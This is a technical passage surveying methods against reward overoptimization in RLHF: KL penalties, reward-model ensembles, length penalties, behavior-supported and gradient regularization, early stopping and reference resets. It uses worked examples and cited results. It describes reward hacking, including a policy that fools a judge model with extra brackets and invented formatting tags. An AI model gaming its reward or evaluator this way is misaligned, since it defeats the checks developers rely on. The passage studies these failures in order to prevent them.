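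The variance rule's result is far below every member's score, so no weighting of the three scores could produce it. Hahami and colleagues point out this defect, using an ensemble of ten in which eight models score a response highly and two do not. But they recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because one can learn little from three to ten scores about the shape of a distribution beyond its variance. (Even the variance has a typical error of about 71 percent with five models.) Their recommendation seems reasonable when the disagreement is roughly symmetric, but a single outlier among three scores is close to the worst case for the variance rule.

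In the example, the excess does no harm. If the developer also keeps the KL penalty at β = 1, the true reward is about 0.445 whether D's reward is 0.41, 0 or −20, compared with 0.404 when D's reward is 4. But if D had been an excellent and unusual answer that only one of the three models scored highly, all three lower values would have made the policy less likely to produce it.

The same paper contains a result that is awkward for anyone who holds the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty and the hedging view at once. In the Bayesian reading, the likelihood that a response is good is exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, Bayes' rule says to average this likelihood over p, and the effective reward becomes

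β · log E[exp(r/β)].

This value is never lower than the mean. For Gaussian uncertainty it equals the mean plus the variance divided by 2β, so the variance term has changed sign and uncertainty now makes a response more attractive. The likelihood grows exponentially with the reward, so a modest chance of a very high score outweighs a larger chance of a poor one. For D the result is about 10.9, and a policy trained on it with β = 1 would write D about 97 percent of the time. The two readings give the same policy when the reward is known, but when it is uncertain, which is the case that matters for overoptimization, one penalizes uncertainty and the other rewards it.

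Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the ensemble's adversary and the KL penalty, but only for simplicity. With a shared β, a strong KL penalty makes the correction for uncertainty small, and they conclude that the ensemble's plain mean should then be enough. A developer who sets the two separately can combine a weak KL penalty with a very pessimistic ensemble, or the reverse.

### The same form with different information

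With both restraints, the developer prepares for the worst reward in some set. The two are also easy to combine. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of several reward estimates for each response and then subtracts a KL penalty, so its objective includes both worst cases.

But the KL adversary's set depends only on the reference model and β, while the ensemble adversary's set depends on how much the reward models disagree about a particular response. The example shows the effect of this difference at β = 1, with each adversary acting alone.

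| Response | Actual overestimate | KL adversary takes | Ensemble adversary takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 0 | −0.63 | 0 |
| B, good | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| C, padded | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| D, rare exploit | 5 | 3.37 | 3.59 |

The two deductions from D are nearly equal, but only by coincidence. If all three reward models had given D a score of 4, the ensemble's adversary could take nothing, while the KL adversary would behave exactly as before. If the reference model wrote D a tenth of the time instead of a thousandth, the most the KL adversary could take from D would fall from 6.9 to 2.3, while the ensemble's deduction would stay at 3.59. The ensemble gives no protection on C because all three models share the bias toward length. The KL adversary takes something from C, but only because the policy has made C more likely.

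A length penalty fits this view less easily, because the developer has already decided what the error is and corrects it directly. A penalty on hidden states hedges against reward errors only if the activations are related to those errors.

### An adversary that has to fit the comparisons

Liu, Lu and colleagues tie the adversary to the human preference data. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), the adversary may pick any reward model from a given class, but it pays for fitting the comparisons badly. The developer looks for the policy that maximizes

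min over r of { w · [average of r under π − average of r under π_b − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)] + L(r) }.

Here L(r) is the ordinary training loss of a reward model on the comparisons, w is a weight, and π_b is a baseline policy, for instance one that gives the preferred responses in the data. The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The adversary can lower a response's reward with little effect on the loss if no comparisons in the data bear on that response, but not if many do.

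Training a language model and a reward model against each other like this would be difficult, so Liu and colleagues simplify the problem. They first swap the order, so that the policy responds to the reward model. Its best response is the tilted policy from the previous section, and the value of that response is β · log Z. They then turn the formula for the tilted policy around, which gives r(y) = β · log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z, and substitute this for r. The log Z terms cancel, and apart from a constant, the quantity to minimize is

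w · β · (average of −log π(y) over responses from π_b) + L(β · log [π/π₀]).

The first term is the supervised loss, which developers use to train a model to imitate example answers. The second is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding some imitation to DPO therefore amounts to hedging against the reward models that the data can't rule out.

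Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three responses a, b and c, where a is the best and c is the worst. The only data point is that a beat b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has probability zero, whatever the probability of c, so training may end with half of the probability on c. The supervised loss prevents this by pushing all the probability onto a.

They also prove that the learned policy's shortfall in true reward against a competing policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, provided that the data cover the competing policy. The data cover a policy if, for every reward model in the class, the model's average error on that policy's responses, measured relative to the baseline, is at most a fixed multiple of its root-mean-square error on the comparisons. The data need to cover only the good policy that one hopes to match, so they don't have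 to include examples of every possible hack.

However, the theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class and that people's choices follow it, apart from random noise. All the error then comes from having too little data. If the raters prefer padded answers like C, more comparisons won't reveal a mistake, because under these assumptions padding is part of the true reward.

The swap also needs a condition similar to convexity. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that such conditions don't hold for real language models, and proves that without them DPO plus a supervised loss can lose the guarantee.

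The experiments give the method mild support. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, each with and without the supervised loss. GPT-4 preferred the version trained with the loss in 56 and 54 percent of comparisons, but with 150 examples for each model, chance could easily produce these margins. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. The preferred responses in the training data also stayed more likely than under DPO alone. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of less overoptimization, but the supervised loss directly trains the model to make those responses likely.

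### Whether a KL penalty is pessimistic enough

Huang and colleagues also argue that a KL penalty is not pessimism in any useful sense. In their example, the reference model gives a safe response half the time, and that response is worth 0.5. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2m), where m is the number of comparisons in the data. One is worth 1 and the other 0. The remaining probability is on a fourth response, also worth 0.

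About 13 percent of the time, neither rare response appears in the data, so there is no way to tell from the data which one is good. The reward model may then give the bad one a reward of 1. Under a KL penalty, the odds of the bad response against the safe one are (1/m) · exp(1/(2β)), so the policy prefers the bad one when β is below 1/(2 log m). A larger β avoids the mistake in this example but keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend the failure to every β.

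None of this contradicts the duality, since a lower bound can be valid and still be too low to be useful. The KL penalty's weakness is that, if rewards range from 0 to R, it allows the policy to multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β). Huang and colleagues propose adding a chi-squared penalty, which is based on the policy's average of π(y)/π₀(y) without the logarithm and limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. They also prove that this average bounds how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves away from the reference model. The errors their penalty hedges against therefore reflect how reward models go wrong when data are limited.

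### Two hedges against the same errors

Two methods can assume the same possible errors in the reward and still hedge against them differently. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two ways to hedge when an adversary can change the rewards of the responses to a prompt by a total of at most δ.

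The standard way to hedge is to maximize the lowest average reward the adversary can cause. The adversary lowers the average most by taking all of δ from the most probable response, so the policy limits the loss by spreading its probability over more responses, even ones that the proxy ranks low. In their experiments, the gold reward peaked at only 0.79 with this method, compared with 1.20 for PPO without the hedge and 1.27 for GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

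The other way is to minimize the worst-case regret, which is the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy for the same altered reward. The adversary then does the most damage by raising the reward of a response that the proxy scores highly but the policy seldom gives. The policy still spreads out, but toward responses that the proxy ranks highly. This version peaked at 1.43 without any KL penalty in its objective. Wang and colleagues measure the KL divergence only to adjust δ during training. Their results show that guarding against reward errors can easily do more harm than good.

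### Pessimism in best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a developer can test a hedge without training the policy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, distinguish two ways to apply pessimism, which are to keep the distribution of selected responses close to the base model or to lower each response's score according to its uncertainty. They argue that the first is too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, including unusually good ones.

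Their own method is of the second kind. They train a small network to predict the frozen reward model's hidden states on typical responses from the language model. The predictions tend to be poor on unfamiliar responses, and they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates per question. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the best accuracy (in percent) at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512.

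| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty clearly reduces the decline. But on the two harder tests, the best method picks the response that looks most familiar, without using the reward model's score. That is hard to describe as hedging against errors in a reward estimate. It is closer to the first view, in which staying near typical text provides the protection.

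Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one case described by Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th, probably because the answer didn't give its final number in the required format. The gain also depends on what the predictor learns to predict. When they trained it to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden states, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates never rose above 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for their own version.

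*Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that whether pessimism in best-of-n does more good than harm depends on the distribution of the candidates' scores. If very high scores are rare (a light tail), choosing the top one is fairly safe, but if they are common (a heavy tail), the top score is more likely to be an error. The paper therefore proposes a method that chooses greedily when the tail is light and cautiously when it is heavy.

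Whether a method is optimal also depends on how success is measured. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) use win rate, which is how often a response beats another in a direct comparison, instead of average true reward. Best-of-n is still open to reward hacking on this measure. They give a variant that provably removes the hacking without worsening statistical performance, and they prove that earlier methods are suboptimal when win rate is the goal.

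## The view that each of them corrects a different error

On a third view, the regularizers correct different errors because they depend on different information. A length penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so it penalizes two responses of equal length equally, even if one is a hack. An ensemble's penalty depends on its members' scores, so it treats two responses alike if the members agree about both. A KL penalty depends on probabilities under the policy and the reference model. If a good answer and a hack have the same reference probability and proxy reward, the optimal policy gives them the same probability.

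For response-level penalties the argument is exact. Suppose that training uses a KL penalty of weight β and subtracts a penalty c(y) from the proxy reward. At the optimum, the odds of one response y against another response z are

[π₀(y) / π₀(z)] · exp([r(y) − r(z) − c(y) + c(z)] / β).

If c(y) = c(z), the two penalties cancel, and increasing the penalty's weight doesn't change the relative likelihood of y and z. To make a hack less likely relative to a good response, the developer needs a penalty whose inputs differ between them. This is consistent with the earlier result that any response-level penalty amounts to a new reference model, because the penalty's inputs determine which new reference models it can produce.

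Wang and colleagues agree that the KL penalty can limit the damage from a faulty reward, but they argue that training still maximizes that reward, only over a smaller set of policies. They think correcting the reward is more direct.

### The example with one error removed at a time

In the four-response example, the good response B and the exploit D both have 100 tokens, so no length penalty can change the odds between them. The three reward models agree about B and the padded response C, so no ensemble of those models can change the odds between those two. The table shows the results of adding each restraint to a weak KL penalty (1/β = 2). The length penalty is 0.005 per token, and the ensemble uses the lowest of the three scores.

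| Restraints | A, plain | B, good | C, padded | D, exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | 0.080 | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.391 | −0.100 |
| KL and length penalties | 0.103 | 0.376 | 0.015 | 0.506 | −0.130 |
| KL penalty and ensemble | 0.131 | 0.478 | 0.390 | 0.000 | 0.478 |
| All three | 0.209 | 0.760 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.760 |

The length penalty removes nearly all of C's probability but lowers the policy's true reward, because C has a true reward of zero and the other three responses average −0.131. They receive C's lost probability in proportion to what they already have, and D has more than B. With a stronger KL penalty, at 1/β = 1, D has only 3 percent of the probability, so most of what C loses goes to A and B, and the length penalty raises the true reward from 0.404 to 0.485. The length penalty begins to lower the true reward once 1/β rises above 1.9, where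 D becomes more likely than B.

The ensemble removes D, which raises the true reward to 0.478. But C's share grows from 24 to 39 percent, because all three models score it too high by the same amount. Adding the length penalty then moves most of C's share to B and raises the true reward to 0.760. The penalty lowered the true reward by 0.03 when used alone but raises it by 0.28 when added to the ensemble, so a developer who tested it only alone at this setting would have discarded a useful regularizer.

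With both corrections, B has the highest corrected reward, and weakening the KL penalty further only raises the true reward. At 1/β = 4 the true reward is 0.96, whereas with the KL penalty alone it is at most 0.405 for any β. This result depends on the two corrections covering every error in the example. The length penalty lowers C's reward by 1.5 points more than the others', exactly the amount by which the proxy overrates C. Real proxies also have errors that nobody has listed, and the developer would still want a KL penalty for those.

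Some developers match penalties to particular faults. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes one penalty for length and others for malformed text and failed tool calls. The length penalty applies to successful responses that are much longer than other successful responses to the same prompt, and only when enough of the responses succeed. The other penalties apply to the faulty segment of a response, because a reward for the final outcome can also reinforce earlier mistakes in the response.

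However, using more reward models doesn't necessarily provide more information. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that even models with different random seeds or architectures may share errors.

### Behavior-supported regularization

A reward model should be most reliable on text like its training data, which may include much that the reference model is unlikely to write. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that a KL penalty therefore discourages some text that the reward model scores reliably, and can allow text that it scores unreliably.

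To find the reliable region, Dai and colleagues train a reward model that can also predict text. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues keep both parts, and train the network to score the responses in the comparison data and to predict their tokens. Given any partial response, the network can then estimate how likely each next token would be in the reward model's training data. A token counts as supported if its estimated probability is above 1 in 10,000, and a response counts as supported only if all its tokens do.

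They checked whether the reward model's accuracy differs between supported and unsupported responses. They collected responses during ordinary PPO training, paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and compared the reward model's preference with a gold model's. In three runs, the two agreed on 76, 72 and 75 percent of the pairs with supported responses, but on only 58, 62 and 59 percent of those with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued.

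The training method acts on PPO's value network, which estimates the reward that a partial response will eventually earn. After an unsupported token, the method sets this value to −15, lower than any actual reward, so the policy learns to avoid the token. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, each step improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, the correction no longer changes the values of those tokens. A KL penalty, by contrast, still penalizes the policy for making a response more likely, even a good one.

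The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Behavior-supported regularization reached the highest gold score with every proxy. Under KL penalties of several weights, the gold score began to fall at KL divergences where behavior-supported regularization was still improving it. So in this setting, the two restraints do not give the same true reward at a given KL divergence. They can be combined, and the published algorithm includes a KL term.

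Another test used GPT-4o in place of human raters. After 158 training steps, the policy trained with behavior-supported regularization beat the initial model in 62 percent of comparisons. An ensemble that used the lowest score won 52 percent, and unrestrained PPO won 47 percent. Dai and colleagues did not include a KL penalty in this test, so it provides little evidence about whether their method improves on one.

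One result complicates the idea that each regularizer corrects a different error. Responses grew almost to the maximum length under ordinary PPO and one of the ensembles, but stayed moderate under behavior-supported regularization, which does not measure length. Very long answers may contain tokens that are rare at that point in the reward model's data. A penalty can therefore correct an error that nobody designed it to correct, if the hack also differs from good responses in something the penalty measures.

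The method can't fix errors that the reward model learned from its data. If the raters liked padding, padded responses are supported. The method could also miss the rare exploit in the four-response example. Suppose the reward model's data came from the reference model and the token predictor matches the reference model. D's probability of 0.001 is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each token has a probability of at least 0.001, ten times the threshold. The method would then let both C and D through.

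### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues look for a sign of error in the shape of the proxy reward. A hack often depends on a superficial detail, such as extra brackets that confuse a judge model. Removing that detail would barely change the response but would greatly lower its score, so the hack is at a sharp peak in the proxy reward. A good answer should keep most of its score when its wording changes a little.

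Ideally they would maximize the proxy reward minus a multiple of the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses. But measuring that loss would take new human comparisons throughout training. They therefore use a quantity that the trainer can compute:

J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖².

Here φ stands for the policy's weights, J(φ) is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇J(φ) points in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, and its length ‖∇J(φ)‖ measures how steep the rise is. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the trainer computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. In one experiment this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

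Two propositions connect flatness to accuracy. The first concerns a flat maximum, where small changes to the weights barely lower the average proxy reward. It shows that a policy at such a maximum seldom produces two similar responses with very different proxy scores. The second assumes that the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses. A large gap in proxy reward between two similar responses must then be a mistake. If responses within a distance δ of each other can differ in true reward by at most Lδ, but the proxy's gap exceeds some larger number K, the reward model's loss exceeds that of a perfect one by at least

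2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · (probability of such pairs).

With K = 3 and Lδ = 1, for example, every percentage point of such pairs adds at least 0.001 to the loss.

The propositions require strong assumptions. Responses must be points in a continuous space, the policy must be a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread around a mean response, and the proxy reward must be smooth. Language models produce discrete text, which has no obvious measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using similarity of meaning, but acknowledge that the true reward may not be smooth in reasoning tasks, where only one answer is correct.

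*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about image generators, for which distance is easier to define. It attributes reward hacking to sharp reward surfaces and reduces it by using gradients from a flattened reward model.

Even under these assumptions, the argument rules out only sharp errors. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might favour a flat but wrong maximum. A bias toward length is a plausible example, because each added sentence may raise the score only a little. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe an extreme case where an automatic checker accepts every response. The average reward is then always 1 and the gradient always zero, so the penalty has no effect however many responses are wrong. They also prove that the method, like the KL penalty, contains no information about which accepted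 responses are correct.

At any smooth maximum of J, sharp or flat, the gradient is zero, so the penalty in gradient regularization is zero too. A policy that maximizes the proxy reward therefore also maximizes the penalized objective, and in the first sense of "the same", gradient regularization is equivalent to no regularization. Any protection has to come from its effect on the training path, including the noise in gradients estimated from samples.

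In the four-response example, the weights can be taken to be the logarithms of the four probabilities before normalization, with the policy following the path of mirror descent. The squared length of the gradient is then 0.11 at both the reference model and 1/β = 1. It rises to 0.20 at 1/β = 1.5 and 0.67 at 1/β = 2, as D becomes more likely. By 1/β = 4 it is below 0.001, because the policy writes D more than 99 percent of the time. The penalty therefore discourages the transition to the hack but not the hack once it is complete. These values would be the same if D were an excellent answer with a true reward of 4, since the gradient depends only on the proxy.

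### Results against the KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods under all three kinds of proxy. The reward-model figures in the table are percentages of comparisons won against a reference response, with GPT-4.1 Nano as judge. The other figures are percentages of GSM8K problems solved.

| Proxy reward | Policy parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
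| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge model | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge model | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Gradient regularization did best in every row. Hacking was clearest with the judge model. Without a penalty, the larger policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 percent before training to 1.9 percent. In a run with the smaller policy, the gradient grew just as the hacking began, as the theory predicts.

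The results with rule-based rewards are harder to interpret. The reward combined a check of the answer with several small rewards for formatting, and the policy trained without a penalty focused on formatting. Gradient regularization gave slightly worse formatting and more correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues count the focus on formatting as a kind of reward hacking, but the gain in correct answers could also come from more stable training.

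In the reward-model experiments they tuned both penalties, although with the largest policy they tried only two weights for the KL penalty and one for gradient regularization. In the math experiments they tuned neither, so a better KL weight might narrow the large gap with the judge model.

Another explanation is that flatness helps by keeping the policy varied. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses a closely related method, which improves the policy at the worst point within a small distance of its current weights. The paper applies it to math training with answer checks, where policies tend to concentrate on a few common solutions. Its analysis shows that, under certain conditions, the method slows how fast the gap grows between common and rare correct solutions.

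With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method barely changed accuracy on a single attempt, which was 15.2 percent compared with 15.6. The share of problems with at least one correct solution in 256 attempts rose from 64.8 to 67.3 percent, but the uncertainty on each figure is larger than that increase.

If this explanation is right, gradient regularization overlaps with an entropy bonus and does not target a separate error. The obvious way to find out would be to compare the two, but neither paper includes an entropy bonus in its main comparisons.

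### Whether these methods only redraw the boundary

Someone who holds the distance view can accept these results but argue that the new methods only estimate the safe region around the reference model more accurately. A KL penalty would then roughly approximate the right boundary, because the reward model's data usually come from the reference model.

The reply suggests a test for behavior-supported regularization. If the reward model's data come from the reference model, knowing where those data lie should add little beyond knowing the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods in this setting. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against a human-written reference response.

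| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | KL penalty | Behavior-supported regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 |

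Behavior-supported regularization did better in four of the six settings, but on the instruction task the differences are within the noise and both methods left the policy worse than before. On summaries it did much better with the two smaller policies and much worse with the two larger ones, each run only once. So its advantage is not reliable here, which fits the reply. But if the method were merely a more accurate KL penalty, it should not do 27 points worse.

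The two restraints also permit different changes to the policy. Behavior-supported regularization lets a policy raise a token's probability from just over 1 in 10,000 to certainty without any penalty, while the KL penalty for the same change is β times log 10,000, or about 9.2β. If a token's probability starts just below the threshold, the value correction discourages the policy from using it at any frequency, but the KL penalty is almost zero if the policy uses it rarely.

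The reply is harder to test for gradient regularization. A penalty on steep gradients may simply keep the policy closer to where it started, and the reward-model comparisons also used early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues' main comparisons report final scores rather than true reward at equal KL divergence, so we can't tell from them whether distance explains the gain.

But one of their experiments does count against the reply. With strong gradient regularization, the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell below its initial value, which didn't happen with a KL penalty. The reward model had learned from the starting model's responses, so staying near that model should not make the reward model more accurate than it was at the start. However, the loss also depends on how hard the pairs are to compare, so it could have fallen because the policy's responses came to differ more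 clearly in quality.

The reply also partly supports the argument from inputs, because a more accurate boundary requires information that the reference model's probabilities don't contain. Ono and colleagues' method takes such information from the reward model's last layer. Training makes a response more likely if its score is above the average for its prompt and less likely if it is below. Their method estimates the smallest change to that layer that would move the response's score to the other side of the average. If a very small change is enough, the method reduces or reverses the response's effect on training.

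They tested the method together with KL penalties of several weights, using the smallest policy on summaries. At β = 0.01, adding the method raised the win rate from 21 to 60 percent. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the method, so it could improve results alongside a KL penalty but could not replace the penalty.

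## Does stopping early produce the same model as a KL penalty?

In exact mirror descent, stopping after a certain number of steps gives the same policy as training to the end with a KL penalty. But developers train with algorithms that only approximate mirror descent, so this equivalence may not hold in a real run. The claim that the two methods are interchangeable in practice comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues.

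### The experiment behind the claim

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using a proxy reward model of the same size and varying the weight of the KL penalty between runs. They plotted each run's proxy and gold scores against the KL divergence from the initial policy. The divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, but levelled off when the penalty was strong enough.

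*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the effect of a KL penalty as "akin to early stopping" because the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty's weight. The penalty only made the score settle earlier, at a level that a run without a penalty would also pass through.

At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized runs. The penalty therefore widened the gap between proxy and gold scores without improving the gold score, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their other experiments.

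Gao and colleagues were cautious about this result because they had mostly kept PPO's default settings and had seen some evidence that the finding could be particularly sensitive to such choices. PPO also discourages each update from moving far from a recent policy, which slows the drift away from the initial model. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. Since their experiment compares PPO with and without a KL penalty, we can't infer from it what the penalty would add to an algorithm that had no restraint of its own.

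### Different policies with the same true reward

Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the penalized and unpenalized runs learned different policies, since their proxy scores differ. The four-response example shows how two different policies can still have the same true reward.

| Policy | A, plain | B, good | C, padded | D, exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
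| Optimum under a KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.214 | 0.029 | 0.871 | 0.404 | 0.24 |
| Another policy | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.284 | 0.001 | 0.835 | 0.404 | 0.24 |

Both policies are equally far from the reference model and have the same true reward. But the first produces the exploit D 29 times as often as the second, which relies more on padding. A developer who expects trouble from rare exploits should therefore care which policy they use.

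The pattern in the experiment also can't hold for every reward model. If the proxy were perfect, the proxy and gold scores would be equal, so a penalty that raised one at a given KL divergence would also raise the other. As the proxy improves, the penalty must therefore either start raising the gold score too or stop raising the proxy score. It could stop raising the proxy score if the gain comes from exploiting the proxy's mistakes. A penalized run needs more steps to reach a given KL divergence, and the extra steps may exploit more of those mistakes, so a better proxy would leave fewer to exploit. The experiment used only one size of reward model, so it doesn't show which happens.

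### Coverage collapse

A basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the policy's weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. PPO and GRPO are built on it. In the simplest case each response y has its own weight θ(y), called a logit, and the policy gives y with probability proportional to exp(θ(y)). One step then changes the logit by

learning rate · π(y) · [r(y) − average reward].

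A mirror descent step adds η · r(y) to the logit, without the factor π(y). That factor makes policy gradient slow to change the logits of responses the policy rarely gives, even when their reward is high.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* contains a theorem about how much harm this can do. The proof uses a single prompt and a small number ε. Under the base model, the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, and a runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε and probability 1/3. About 1/ε responses with zero reward share the remaining half of the probability equally.

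At first both good responses beat the average, but the runner-up's logit rises about twice as fast because the policy produces it twice as often. Each worthless response is so rare that its logit hardly falls. The worthless responses therefore lose probability mainly because the runner-up's logit rises, which also lowers the probability of the best response. The average reward rises at every step of this phase, so the reward curve doesn't reveal this loss. By the end of the phase, the probability of the best response is on the order of exp(−1/(4√ε)). Its logit now barely moves, because each change is proportional to that tiny probability.

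The paper calls this coverage collapse, where coverage means how readily the policy generates the highest-reward responses. For any learning rate up to 1/5, the number of steps before the policy stays within ε of the maximum reward is at least

exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 · learning rate · √ε).

With ε = 0.0001, the probability of the best response falls from one in six to less than one in 10 billion, and recovery takes more than 50 billion steps. The gradients are exact, so sampling noise isn't the cause. Sampling from the untrained base model would find the best response after six tries on average.

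The theorem also covers training with a KL penalty to the base model. The policy can get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there only if the penalty coefficient β is at most 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε. A penalty this weak does little to stop the collapse. When a response has become 1,000 times rarer than it was in the base model, the penalty raises its effective reward by log(1,000) · β, which is at most about 15ε, or 0.0015 when ε = 0.0001.

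The policy in the middle of such a run is not optimal under any weight of KL penalty. At every such optimum, the best response is at least half as likely as the runner-up, because it starts out half as likely and has a higher reward. During the collapse, it is billions of times less likely than the runner-up. Stopping early and adding a penalty can therefore give very different policies, even with one prompt, exact gradients and a separate logit for every response.

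However, the loss of reward in this construction is small. While the best response is missing, the policy mostly gives the runner-up, which has a reward of 0.9997 when ε = 0.0001. The paper's simulation uses a larger gap, with rewards of 1 and 0.8, a base probability of 1/16 for the best response, and 100 worthless responses. REINFORCE with a fixed KL penalty needed 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. A version that replaced the reference model with the current policy every 10 steps needed 520, which is a large difference but far from an exponential one.

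### When the highest-reward response is a hack

The theorem treats the reward as correct. If the response with the highest proxy reward is a hack, a training method that is slow to find it offers some protection. The four-response example shows this when each response has its own logit and we run policy gradient with exact gradients, no penalty and a learning rate of 1. After eight steps, the policy is as far from the reference model as the optimum under a KL penalty with 1/β = 1.33.

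| Policy | A, plain | B, good | C, padded | D, exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, trained to the end | 0.233 | 0.435 | 0.254 | 0.078 | 1.128 | 0.356 | 0.542 |
| No penalty, stopped after 8 steps | 0.111 | 0.696 | 0.192 | 0.001 | 0.988 | 0.695 | 0.542 |

The stopped policy has almost twice the true reward. No KL penalty on its own achieves a true reward above 0.405 in this example. B is common from the start, so its logit rises quickly, while D stays at about one response in a thousand. True reward also peaks at the eighth step, because C has a higher proxy reward than B and gradually displaces it. D takes over only much later.

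As in the experiment of Gao and colleagues, the penalized policy has the higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence. But here the true rewards differ widely, so the equal gold scores they found depended on their setting. The example also doesn't show that stopping is better in general. If D were an excellent answer, the stopped policy would have missed it. In a real network, training on one response also changes the probabilities of others, so a rare hack that resembles common responses could become likely much faster than it does here.

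### Resetting the reference model

The KL penalty doesn't prevent coverage collapse because the developer has to keep it weak when the reference model is fixed. With reference resets, the developer can use a strong penalty because the reference model moves with the policy. The policy then stays close to where it started in each round, and each round approximates one step of mirror descent. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that if every round ends close enough to its own optimum, the final reward is almost as high as under exact mirror descent. For most prompts, the policy also always gives the highest-reward responses at least half as often as the base model did.

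This explains why resets might raise the proxy reward faster, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect a higher true reward. In the four-response example, training that follows mirror descent more closely would reach the exploit sooner.

Ackermann and colleagues measured the effect on true reward when models summarize Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They trained four policies using GRPO, with and without a reset every 200 steps, and tuned the KL weight for each method. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model scored higher than a reference summary.

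| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
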